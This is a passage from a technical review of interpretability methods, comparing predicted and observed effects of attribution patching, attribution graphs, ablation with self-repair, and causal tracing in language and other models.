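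One attention head in GPT-2, which detects repeated names, had a true effect of 0.765 on the names task, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, 4.4 times too small, and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who looked only at the top 20 would have missed it. The single correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the method would also have flagged it for checking. Zhang and Wang say this is part of a pattern in which attribution patching underestimates the effects of heads whose activations change a lot.

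Gradient-based estimates can therefore be too high or too low. The outlying connections in the docstring model had smaller effects than predicted, and this head had a much larger one, so a researcher can't safely correct the estimates by shrinking them all.

### Larger errors in the residual stream

The size of the error also depends on which part of the model the intervention changes. The next table gives Zhang and Wang's median relative errors by part, mostly on factual prompts. The ranges cover the models they tested. These are medians over many components, so they aren't comparable with the top-5 errors above.

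| What is changed | Gradient only | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% |
| MLP neurons, after the activation function | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% |
| MLP neurons, before the activation function | 32.8–35.4% | 11.7–15.6% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream | 42.1–45.4% | 13.6–14.2% |

Of these, changing the residual stream is closest to steering. The median error of 42% to 45% supports the warning from Kramár and colleagues, though it was measured only on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. This error doesn't transfer directly to steering, because a patch replaces one real activation with another, while a steering vector can push an activation well beyond its normal range. The approximation might be worse there, but much better when the steering coefficient is small.

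The error depended only modestly on the behavioural measure. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the median error was 33% for a raw logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for a probability. So the final conversion into probabilities caused little of the error here, although it caused all of it in the worked example.

Estimates for single features were far more accurate. Zhang and Wang used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-2's residual stream into features, and patched about 2,500 of them at each of two layers. The correlation between estimated and true effects was at least 0.9996. Each feature makes up only a small part of the activation, so patching it changes the activation only slightly. The steering study described earlier made much larger changes, and its predictions failed at five times a feature's highest natural activation.

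### Two robot models

A gradient-based method can work well on one model and fail on another that does the same job. Wulff and Cangelosi studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). They altered the instructions, for example by replacing words with synonyms, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then patched activations in the part of each model that generates movements and measured how the error in the predicted movements changed.

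The correlation between estimated and observed effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The rank correlations were similar to these, at 0.972 and 0.097 respectively, so the estimates for π0.5 also failed to put the layers in the right order.

The worst failures in π0.5 came from reversed directions. At four layers, the estimates were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the observed effects were between −0.05 and −0.35, dozens to hundreds of times larger in magnitude. Without the reversed directions, the rank correlation rose to 0.251 but was still not significant, and the ordinary correlation barely changed. Because the estimates were worst in early layers, Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear responses build up over the layers after the patch. That doesn't explain why GR00T N1.7 was so much more predictable,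 and the two models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

A high correlation between estimated and observed effects doesn't establish that the estimates are the right size, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Wulff and Cangelosi nevertheless take the high correlation in GR00T N1.7 as evidence that the estimates were right in size as well as order. They plot the estimates against the observed effects but don't report a slope.

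### Using a few real measurements to correct the rest

All the corrections so far rely on more gradient calculations. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead run some of the real patches and use the errors they find to correct the other estimates. They call the method Guided-AP. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer by attribution patching.
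2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw the same number at random from each, 64 in total.
3. Patch these neurons and calculate each error, observed minus predicted.
4. Patch another 192 neurons, choosing those with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error of the first 64 to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.

For instance, if the errors of the 64 neurons have a median of −0.02, an unmeasured neuron with an estimate of 0.05 gets a corrected estimate of 0.03. This correction changes the intercept and leaves the slope at 1, whereas Erramilli's correction, described earlier, changed only the slope.

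Guided-AP helps because errors on one prompt often have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases tested on Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors shared a sign. Guided-AP reduced the average absolute error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

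Plain attribution patching was already accurate in a subset of the Gemma tests, with a total error of 1.4% to 1.8% of the total true effect. Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. It is unclear whether a shared offset would help as much with larger errors like those in the residual stream.

The sample needs to be random. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and applying it to the rest. This increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on two of the three Gemma tasks. Components with large estimates evidently have different errors from typical ones.

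A second version of Guided-AP corrects each component's average effect over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 real patches of attention heads across 50 prompts. For each measured head, they calculated the average error and added it to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, leaving the estimates for unmeasured heads unchanged. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B, although they had measured fewer than a fifth of the heads. Averaging the 1,600 measured effects without using the gradient-based estimates gave 6 to 15 times as much error as the correction did.

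The same procedure increased the error by 52% on the names task with Qwen2.5-7B and had no clear benefit on subject-verb agreement with either model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on names to their choice of measurements. For each prompt, they patched heads that had large estimates, so the errors they recorded for a head came from prompts on which its estimate was unusually large and may not represent its behaviour on other prompts. The same problem could arise in steering if a researcher tested gradient-based forecasts only on the vectors or prompts with the largest predicted effects and then used the results to correct the other forecasts.

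## Do maps of a model's computation predict the effect of changing its features?

A gradient-based estimate predicts an intervention's effect on the output but doesn't describe the steps in between. An attribution graph maps those steps for one prompt by showing which features affect which others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used version developed at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers can calculate influence scores from the graph, which rank features by how strongly they should affect one another. They can also run the simplified model behind the graph, which predicts the size and direction of each change. The rankings have been fairly accurate, but the predicted sizes become much less accurate over several layers.

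### A simplified copy of the model

The simplified model depends on transcoders. A transcoder is a trained dictionary that imitates an MLP layer: it takes the MLP's input and predicts its output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write its two steps as

feature activations: z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

predicted MLP output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, and the function f sets most feature activations to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. Each active feature adds its own vector, a column of W_dec, to the output. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

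Swapping every MLP for the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests this kind of replacement in image classifiers. Replacing the last two MLPs hardly affected accuracy, but replacing all of them at every position clearly lowered it.

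To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which makes three further changes:

- It adds each transcoder error back as a constant.
- It freezes the attention weights at their original values.
- It freezes the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides activations to keep their scale steady.

The activations and logits then match the original model's exactly on that prompt. The added errors can account for most of this match. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), the KL divergence from the original model's output averaged 0.0014 with the errors and 46.96 without them over ten samples. Because the match holds by construction, it is not evidence that the two models would respond alike if someone changed a feature. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model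 to a Taylor approximation, like the one used in attribution patching.

### From a graph to an influence score

The only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. Below that threshold, each feature has a preactivation, which is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These nodes are features, token embeddings and the transcoder errors. The graph's edges are the contributions:

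edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An edge from feature s to feature t has a sign and a size. If its value is 3, removing s lowers t's preactivation by 3, not counting any effect through other features.

To count every route, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide the edges entering each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. They put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence matrix adds up paths of every length:

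B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

Take three features, P, Q and R. Q receives 4 from P and 4 from other nodes. R receives 1 from P, 3 from Q and 1 from other nodes. After normalisation, the edge from P to Q is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, the edge from P to R is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, and the edge from Q to R is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. P can reach R directly or through Q, so

influence of P on R = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5

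In this case the score also accurately predicts the effect of removing P. Removing P halves Q, which cuts Q's contribution to R from 3 to 1.5, and also removes P's direct contribution of 1. R therefore falls by exactly half, from 5 to 2.5. The score would be just as accurate for any graph in which every edge is positive and no feature crosses its threshold.

When some edges are negative, the influence score no longer matches the effect of removal. Suppose P's direct edge to R is −1 instead of 1. The influence is still 0.5, because the calculation ignores signs. But R now starts at 3, and removing P subtracts 1.5 and adds back 1, so R falls to 2.5. This 17% fall is a third of the 50% expected from the score. If the direct edge were −2, removing P would raise R.

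The score also has no units. If every input to R were ten times larger, removing P would change R by ten times as much, but the influence would still be 0.5. Influence can therefore rank effects, but like cosine similarity, it cannot predict their size without a conversion.

### How well influence ranks effects

Ameisen and colleagues tested the scores on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in each graph and measuring how much each ablation changed the model's output distribution. A feature's influence on the output, which counts indirect paths, predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both did better than the strength of the feature's activation.

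They then measured the effect of each ablation on later features. To match the unsigned scores, they divided each change by the later feature's original activation and took the absolute value. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. In the three examples they plot, few pairs of features had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

With a correlation of 0.72, influence is useful for choosing which features to test first, but not for predicting how large their effects will be. Ameisen and colleagues could have fitted a calibration slope, since they already expressed the effects as fractions. The three-feature example suggests that influence scores would be too high wherever positive and negative paths partly cancel. Self-repair, in which other components make up for the ablated one, would lower the observed effects further.

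### Errors in size grow over the layers

The local replacement model's predictions have signs and units, unlike the influence scores. Ameisen and colleagues tested the model by making the same change in it and in the original, with attention frozen in both. They then compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer.

One layer after the intervention, the predicted and observed changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is normalised by the squared length of the observed change, rescaling the predictions could have reduced it only to about 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Most of the error at that layer was therefore in the direction of the predicted change rather than its size.

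The predicted direction became gradually less accurate over further layers, while Ameisen and colleagues say that compounding errors can be "catastrophically detrimental" to the predicted size. The problem was worse for larger dictionaries, even though they reconstructed ordinary activations better. So a transcoder that copies a model's normal behaviour more closely doesn't necessarily predict the effects of interventions better.

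Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the errors. In the original model, if an activation doubles in length, its denominator roughly doubles too, so the next layer receives a vector of about the same length as before. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old denominator, so its next layer receives a vector about twice as long as it should be, and the error can grow in later layers. This would fit the pattern of errors, because dividing a vector by the wrong number changes its length but not its direction.

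They conclude that predictions are reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later. This is a serious limitation for steering, because the effect of a vector added halfway through a model still passes through half of the layers.

### Which confirmations are informative?

Ameisen and colleagues also used interventions to check individual graphs, but their method made some predictions almost certain to succeed. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding its vector at each one while the model runs could count its effect twice. For example, the change written at layer 2 might already cause part of the change at layer 3. To avoid this, they used constrained patching, which calculates the altered MLP outputs once and holds them fixed up to a chosen layer. Later layers then respond normally, except that attention stays frozen.

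Within the fixed range, an altered feature can affect another feature only through its direct contribution. The graph's edges are calculated the same way, so the experiment is "nearly forced" to confirm them, and it is certain to do so if the range ends at the target feature's layer.

Suppressing a feature tests a graph mainly through the indirect effects. If a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. Whether C and the word change as expected depends on the original model's response, so only those results can show that the graph is wrong. In the test that gave the correlation of 0.72, the fixed range covered each ablated feature's layer and the next two. Some of the agreement may therefore come from direct effects that were almost certain to match the prediction, and a separate correlation for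 indirect effects would be more informative.

An arithmetic example tests a graph's predictions beyond the direct effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, correctly answers 95 to the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the rough size. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should make the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but this simple reading of it didn't reliably predict the new digit.

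Hanna and Ameisen measured how much indirect effects matter in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models had to complete prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The right choice depends on the next word (here, "accountant"), and some models already had active features for that word. Hanna and Ameisen set those features to zero where a model chose the right article, and raised them to five times their usual activation where it chose the wrong one. Zeroing the features made the right article less likely and boosting them made it more likely. Both effects appeared almost only when the right article was "an". Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

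They then repeated the interventions while stopping the other features from responding. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. A prediction from the direct edges alone would have missed most of the effect, including the part that passes through features that promote "a" or "an".

### Why do features need such large pushes?

Ameisen and colleagues found that setting a feature to zero often didn't change the output meaningfully, even when a graph showed that the feature mattered. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations instead. When they added a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often had to use activations well above its typical level.

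In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains groups of features that promote particular letters, including one for "A" as the second letter. Suppressing the "A" group had only a minor effect on the answer at a strength of −1, which reverses a feature's activation, but a visible effect at −5. Ameisen and colleagues say the effect at −1 was weak because the "A" group contains only one feature, compared with six in the "D" group, and because it affects the answer only through another group, which promotes "DA".

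These interventions are larger than they look from their strength values. Setting a feature to zero (ablating it) changes it by the amount of its original activation. A strength of −1 changes it by twice that amount, and −5 by six times. If the response were linear, the effect at −5 would be six times the effect of ablation.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph, but that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. Many features often do similar jobs, so changing one leaves the others in place. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, which had to choose between two names. The logit difference in favour of the right name averaged 3.71. Ablating a feature for one name lowered this difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that name was the answer. But when fifteen such features were ablated together, the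 right name still ranked first in 98% of prompts.

A feature with a small share of influence should have a small effect, so needing a strength of −5 doesn't in itself mean that the effect was smaller than predicted. But such a large change makes these experiments weaker tests of effect size, because linearisation error can be large at −5. For each group of features in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the patching range that suppressed the answer most, which favours large effects. They describe this kind of validation as very coarse, and say that ideally researchers could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other.

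### Similar tests in other models

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to image generators and compared influence with the effects of ablation in the original model. For each of 86 graphs from FLUX.1[schnell], they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated each one, and measured the change in the preactivations of the other 29. They didn't freeze attention or later layers, so the original model could respond fully, which makes the test stricter than constrained patching.

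FLUX processes the image and the text prompt in separate streams, and each graph explains one target feature in one of these streams. Mazur and colleagues later repeated the test on two other image generators, using only image features.

| Model | Stream of the target feature | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Image | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Text | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | Image | 0.62 |
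| SD3.5-medium | Image | 0.58 |

These correlations are somewhat lower than the 0.72 from Ameisen and colleagues, but the tests differ too much for a precise comparison. On FLUX.1[schnell], the Pearson correlations were 0.77 for image targets and 0.74 for text targets, higher than the Spearman correlations. Mazur and colleagues attribute this difference to a few high-influence pairs whose effects closely followed the predictions.

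Mazur and colleagues also plotted predicted influence against observed effects for four graphs. Observed effects tended to increase with predicted influence, but pairs with similar influence could have effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. Some of this scatter may come from the units, because they compared influence, which is a share of each feature's input, with the raw change in preactivation. As in the three-feature example, two targets with the same influence score can change by very different amounts because one has larger inputs. Dividing each change by the target's original preactivation might have reduced the scatter, though the result would be unstable when that preactivation is close to zero. Mazur and colleagues note that influence has no units and therefore report only correlations.

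A more complete graph didn't necessarily give better rankings. After Mazur and colleagues trimmed the graphs, features accounted for an average of 84% of the input to text targets and 46% for image targets, with much of the rest coming from errors. Yet influence predicted the ranking of effects better for image targets. On 30 targets, tripling the computing budget for building each graph raised the Spearman correlation only from 0.658 to 0.691.

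Large pushes were needed here too, at strengths from −15 to −80 in most of the experiments. One experiment used prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which the model tends to draw in red. The unmodified model produced the requested colour in 36% of images. Suppressing one feature for red at −80 raised this to 56%, and also suppressing three features chosen from its graph raised it to 82%. A much simpler method, choosing the three features that were most often active alongside the red one, gave 77%, which was not significantly different. The features chosen from the graph ruined the object less often, in 14% of images instead of 22%. But each graph took about 40 minutes to build and check on a high-end chip, far longer than it takes to ablate one feature and look at the result.

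The closest recent test on a language model used features from sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) used three types of autoencoder to build graphs with signed edges for 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, they nudged the source feature throughout one turn and measured the change in the target's preactivation. The edge's sign matched the direction of the change in nearly 100% of the 36,000 interventions, and in at least 95% of those in every graph.

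The sizes agreed less well. The correlations between edge weights and observed effects were substantial, but they fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues think this is because longer conversations accumulate more of the nonlinear effects that their gradient-based edges leave out. Some of the disagreement also came from the design of their test. They nudged every source feature by the same amount, whereas an edge weight depends on how active the source is. If two features have the same effect per unit but one is ten times as active, its edge gets ten times the weight, even though equal nudges to the two features produce equal effects. Scaling each nudge to the feature's activation would test the predicted sizes more fairly.

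## Why can removing a component matter less than its direct contribution suggests?

Errors in attribution graphs grow as an intervention's effects pass through later layers. A simpler way to forecast the effect of removing an attention head or MLP ignores those layers. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and researchers can calculate how much that vector directly adds to the correct answer's logit. Removing the component often lowers the logit by much less than this amount.

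### Direct and total effects

Let c be the vector a component adds at the last token position, u the correct answer's unembedding vector, and S the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. Then

direct contribution = (c · u) ÷ S

If S stays fixed, the logit is the sum of all the components' direct contributions plus a constant. Ablation replaces c with another vector, c′, and has two effects:

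direct effect = (c′ · u − c · u) ÷ S

total effect = logit after ablation − logit before

Zero ablation sets c′ to zero, so its direct effect is minus the component's direct contribution. This equals the total effect if nothing else changes, including the later layers' outputs and S. For a logit difference, u is the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. In their example, an attention head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the observed drop is 40% of the predicted drop.

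### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from the same layer on 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's original top token. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

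McGrath and colleagues found two reasons why ablating an attention layer had less effect than its direct contribution suggested. First, a later attention layer often contributed more after the ablation. They named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that regrows its heads. Second, late MLP layers normally lower the top token's logit, which they call erasure, but lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was gone.

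In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so observed effects were about 30% of the direct prediction. This suggests a calibration slope of roughly 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response, so a single correction factor might have worked well for that layer.

A correction factor would have failed in the early layers, where total effects were large but direct effects were close to zero. Early layers mostly produce information that later layers use, so ablating them does its damage indirectly. A component at an earlier token position can't affect the next token directly, because its output has to pass through a later attention head first. The effect predicted from its direct contribution is therefore zero, and multiplying it by a correction factor still gives zero.

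### Normalisation and erasure

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. Their models included GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B, which are all old now. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, and they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers.

Some of it came from the final normalisation. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the total vector. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If no other component responds,

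total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The total effect is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A 2% change in the normalisation has offset 38% of the head's direct effect.

Another part of the gap came from individual neurons that erase some of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head and examined the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. On more than 40% of the tokens, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

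### Why one correction factor isn't enough

The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case ablating a helpful head made the correct token more likely. For some heads with large direct effects, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear correlation between the direct effect and the observed change. The neurons responsible for the repair also varied, and for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

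Suppose a researcher uses a head's direct effect to predict that ablating it will change the logits of two tokens by −0.5 each, but the actual changes are −0.5 and +0.1. The average change is −0.2, so the researcher might multiply the predictions by 0.4. The corrected predictions are right on average, but each is off by 0.3. The original predictions were off by 0 and 0.6, so the average absolute error is 0.3 either way.

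The same problem affects Rushing and Nanda's best-known figure, that normalisation repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect. They calculated the repaired share for each token, capped it between 0% and 100%, and averaged the results. The average would also be 30% if normalisation repaired the whole effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest, and multiplying predictions by 0.7 would then be wrong for every token. They present the figure as a rough indication because the uncapped shares were too extreme to interpret.

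### Less repair in larger models

A 2026 study suggests that the correction would also have to change with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the task of choosing between two names in six Pythia models trained on the same data. They ablated heads that promote the correct name, choosing how many to remove so that each model lost a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They then divided the response into four parts:

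observed fall = contribution removed − reduced suppression − other heads − MLPs − normalisation

"Reduced suppression" comes from two heads per model that normally lower the logit of a name the model already favours. The table gives average changes in the logit difference between the names. A negative observed fall means the model favoured the correct name more after the ablation.

| Model | Contribution removed | Reduced suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Observed fall |
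|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss, while in the two largest about 68% of it reached the output. A correction factor fitted on the 410M model would therefore predict almost no effect on the 12B model. Most of the compensation came from reduced suppression at 410M, but nearly all of it came from other heads at 1B and 1.4B.

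Gupta and colleagues confirmed that these responses mattered by holding the suppressing heads and the most responsive other heads at their original outputs. In the 410M model, the logit difference then fell by 0.73, close to the direct prediction of 0.80. In the 2.8B model it fell by 1.77, twice the direct prediction. Responses in the larger models therefore still reduced the drop, although the average contribution of their other heads barely rose. That average may have stayed low because some heads reduced the drop while others increased it, but Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this.

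Reducing the precision of the heads' weights to 4 bits, instead of ablating the heads, produced the same trend. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% at 410M to 91% at 12B, though not steadily. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125M to 98% at 6.7B.

These results all come from one task with templated prompts, and model size isn't the only factor. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 32% in Pythia-6.9B here, but they ablated whole layers and used factual prompts. The amount of damage may matter too. When Gupta and colleagues removed the top ten heads from each model, the loss was between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, and repair was about 80% at 410M parameters and 29% at 12B.

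### Is anything being repaired?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair comes from a fixed relationship already present in the intact model, although the term suggests that a component starts compensating once another is gone. They studied four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, they identified one or two core neurons that accounted for more than half of the difference between the verdicts.

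They then changed the core neurons' activations by controlled amounts, or doses. A dose λ of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on a true statement and the matching false one, and −1 swaps it for its value on the other statement. They found that a later unit's contribution to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

If γ is negative, the unit opposes the core neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. For example, with b = 0 and γ = −0.5, the unit lowers the correct verdict's score by 0.5 in the intact model, has no effect at a dose of 0, and raises the score by 0.5 at −1. A researcher who only compared the model before and after ablation might conclude that the unit had become active to compensate for the ablation.

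Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the R² was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. This is one of the few successful predictions of the size of a compensating response, although the test doses lay between the fitted ones and responses levelled off beyond −1. The model's weights also roughly predicted which slopes would be steepest, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

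These results offer one explanation for the noise Rushing and Nanda observed. An ordinary ablation gives each prompt a different dose, so the response would vary between prompts even if γ stayed the same. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Rushing and Nanda also found different neurons responding on different tokens. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

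The two studies also differ on normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations between matched statements, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas removing a head often does. The percentages also have different denominators, since Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of the head's direct effect and the 4.5% is a share of the response.

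If later components already oppose a signal in the intact model, they might also oppose a steering vector that strengthens it. Rushing and Nanda ran a small test of this by adding an attention head's output, at one, three and five times its original size, to the residual stream that the same head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, roughly in proportion to the amount added, while some other heads contributed more. Predicting a steering vector's total effect from its direct effect could therefore give a value that is too high or too low.

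### The result depends on the ablation method

The idea of a dose also helps explain why different ablation methods give different results. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. On the true statement, the common methods correspond to these doses:

| Replacement | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a similar true statement | 3 | 1 |
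| Average of the two values | 2 | 0 |
| Value from the false statement | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation moves this activation three times as far as mean ablation does, taking it past its value on the false statement. If the two values had been 3 and −3, zero and mean ablation would have been identical. Resample ablation can have almost no effect or a large one, depending on which prompt the replacement comes from.

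Calculating the direct effect from the actual replacement value accounts for some of this. If every later response were linear, the prediction and the response would grow in proportion, and the share repaired would be the same for each method. But large doses can go beyond the linear range. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for activation patching. A measured patching effect includes interactions with other components, which grow with the distance between the old and new activations. These interactions are negligible only when the model's response between the two activations is nearly linear.

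The effect of normalisation can also depend on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda compared the methods on the tokens where the head contributed most. The final normalisation enlarged the remaining contributions on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They also tested a head in the model's last layer, where only the normalisation could change in response, and found that zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, the three methods changed the normalisation by similar amounts.

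### Removing several heads at once

Components that back each other up can each still look unimportant when their total effects are measured separately. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that promote the correct name in GPT-2 Small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Erramilli's sum of separate effects, described earlier, fell short in the same way for these kinds of heads.

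Gong and colleagues identify backup heads by measuring how much a head's ablation effect grows after the main heads are removed. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It was much worse at predicting how much repair each head would provide. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation with measured repair was 0.12.

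Adding up direct contributions can work better. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the letters B and C and measured the logit difference between two answer words. Switching from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs changed this difference. They added up a set of heads' direct contributions to that change, then measured how much of the change disappeared when they set all those heads' outputs to zero. They did this for 500 sets of heads in each of four letter orders.

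The correlation between the sum and the observed reduction was 0.84 to 0.92, depending on the order of the letters. When Li and colleagues instead replaced the heads' outputs with averages from the opposite letter count, the correlation between the sum and the resulting change was 0.76 to 0.88. The sums were therefore a good guide to which sets of heads mattered most. But Li and colleagues don't report a calibration slope, so it is unclear how much of each loss the rest of the model made up for.

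## Does finding where information sits predict how well editing or steering it will work?

Patching and ablation show which parts of a model matter for an answer. Researchers often use those results to decide where to edit the model, and they similarly use probes to choose a steering direction. Both practices assume that a measure of where information sits also predicts how well an intervention there will work, but this assumption has mostly failed when tested.

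### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is the form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues used to choose which layer to edit. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally, save its activations and record the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model can't tell which landmark the prompt is about.
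3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value and let the later layers respond.

In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. The tracing effect is the share of this loss that the restored activation recovers:

tracing effect = (restored − noisy) ÷ (normal − noisy)

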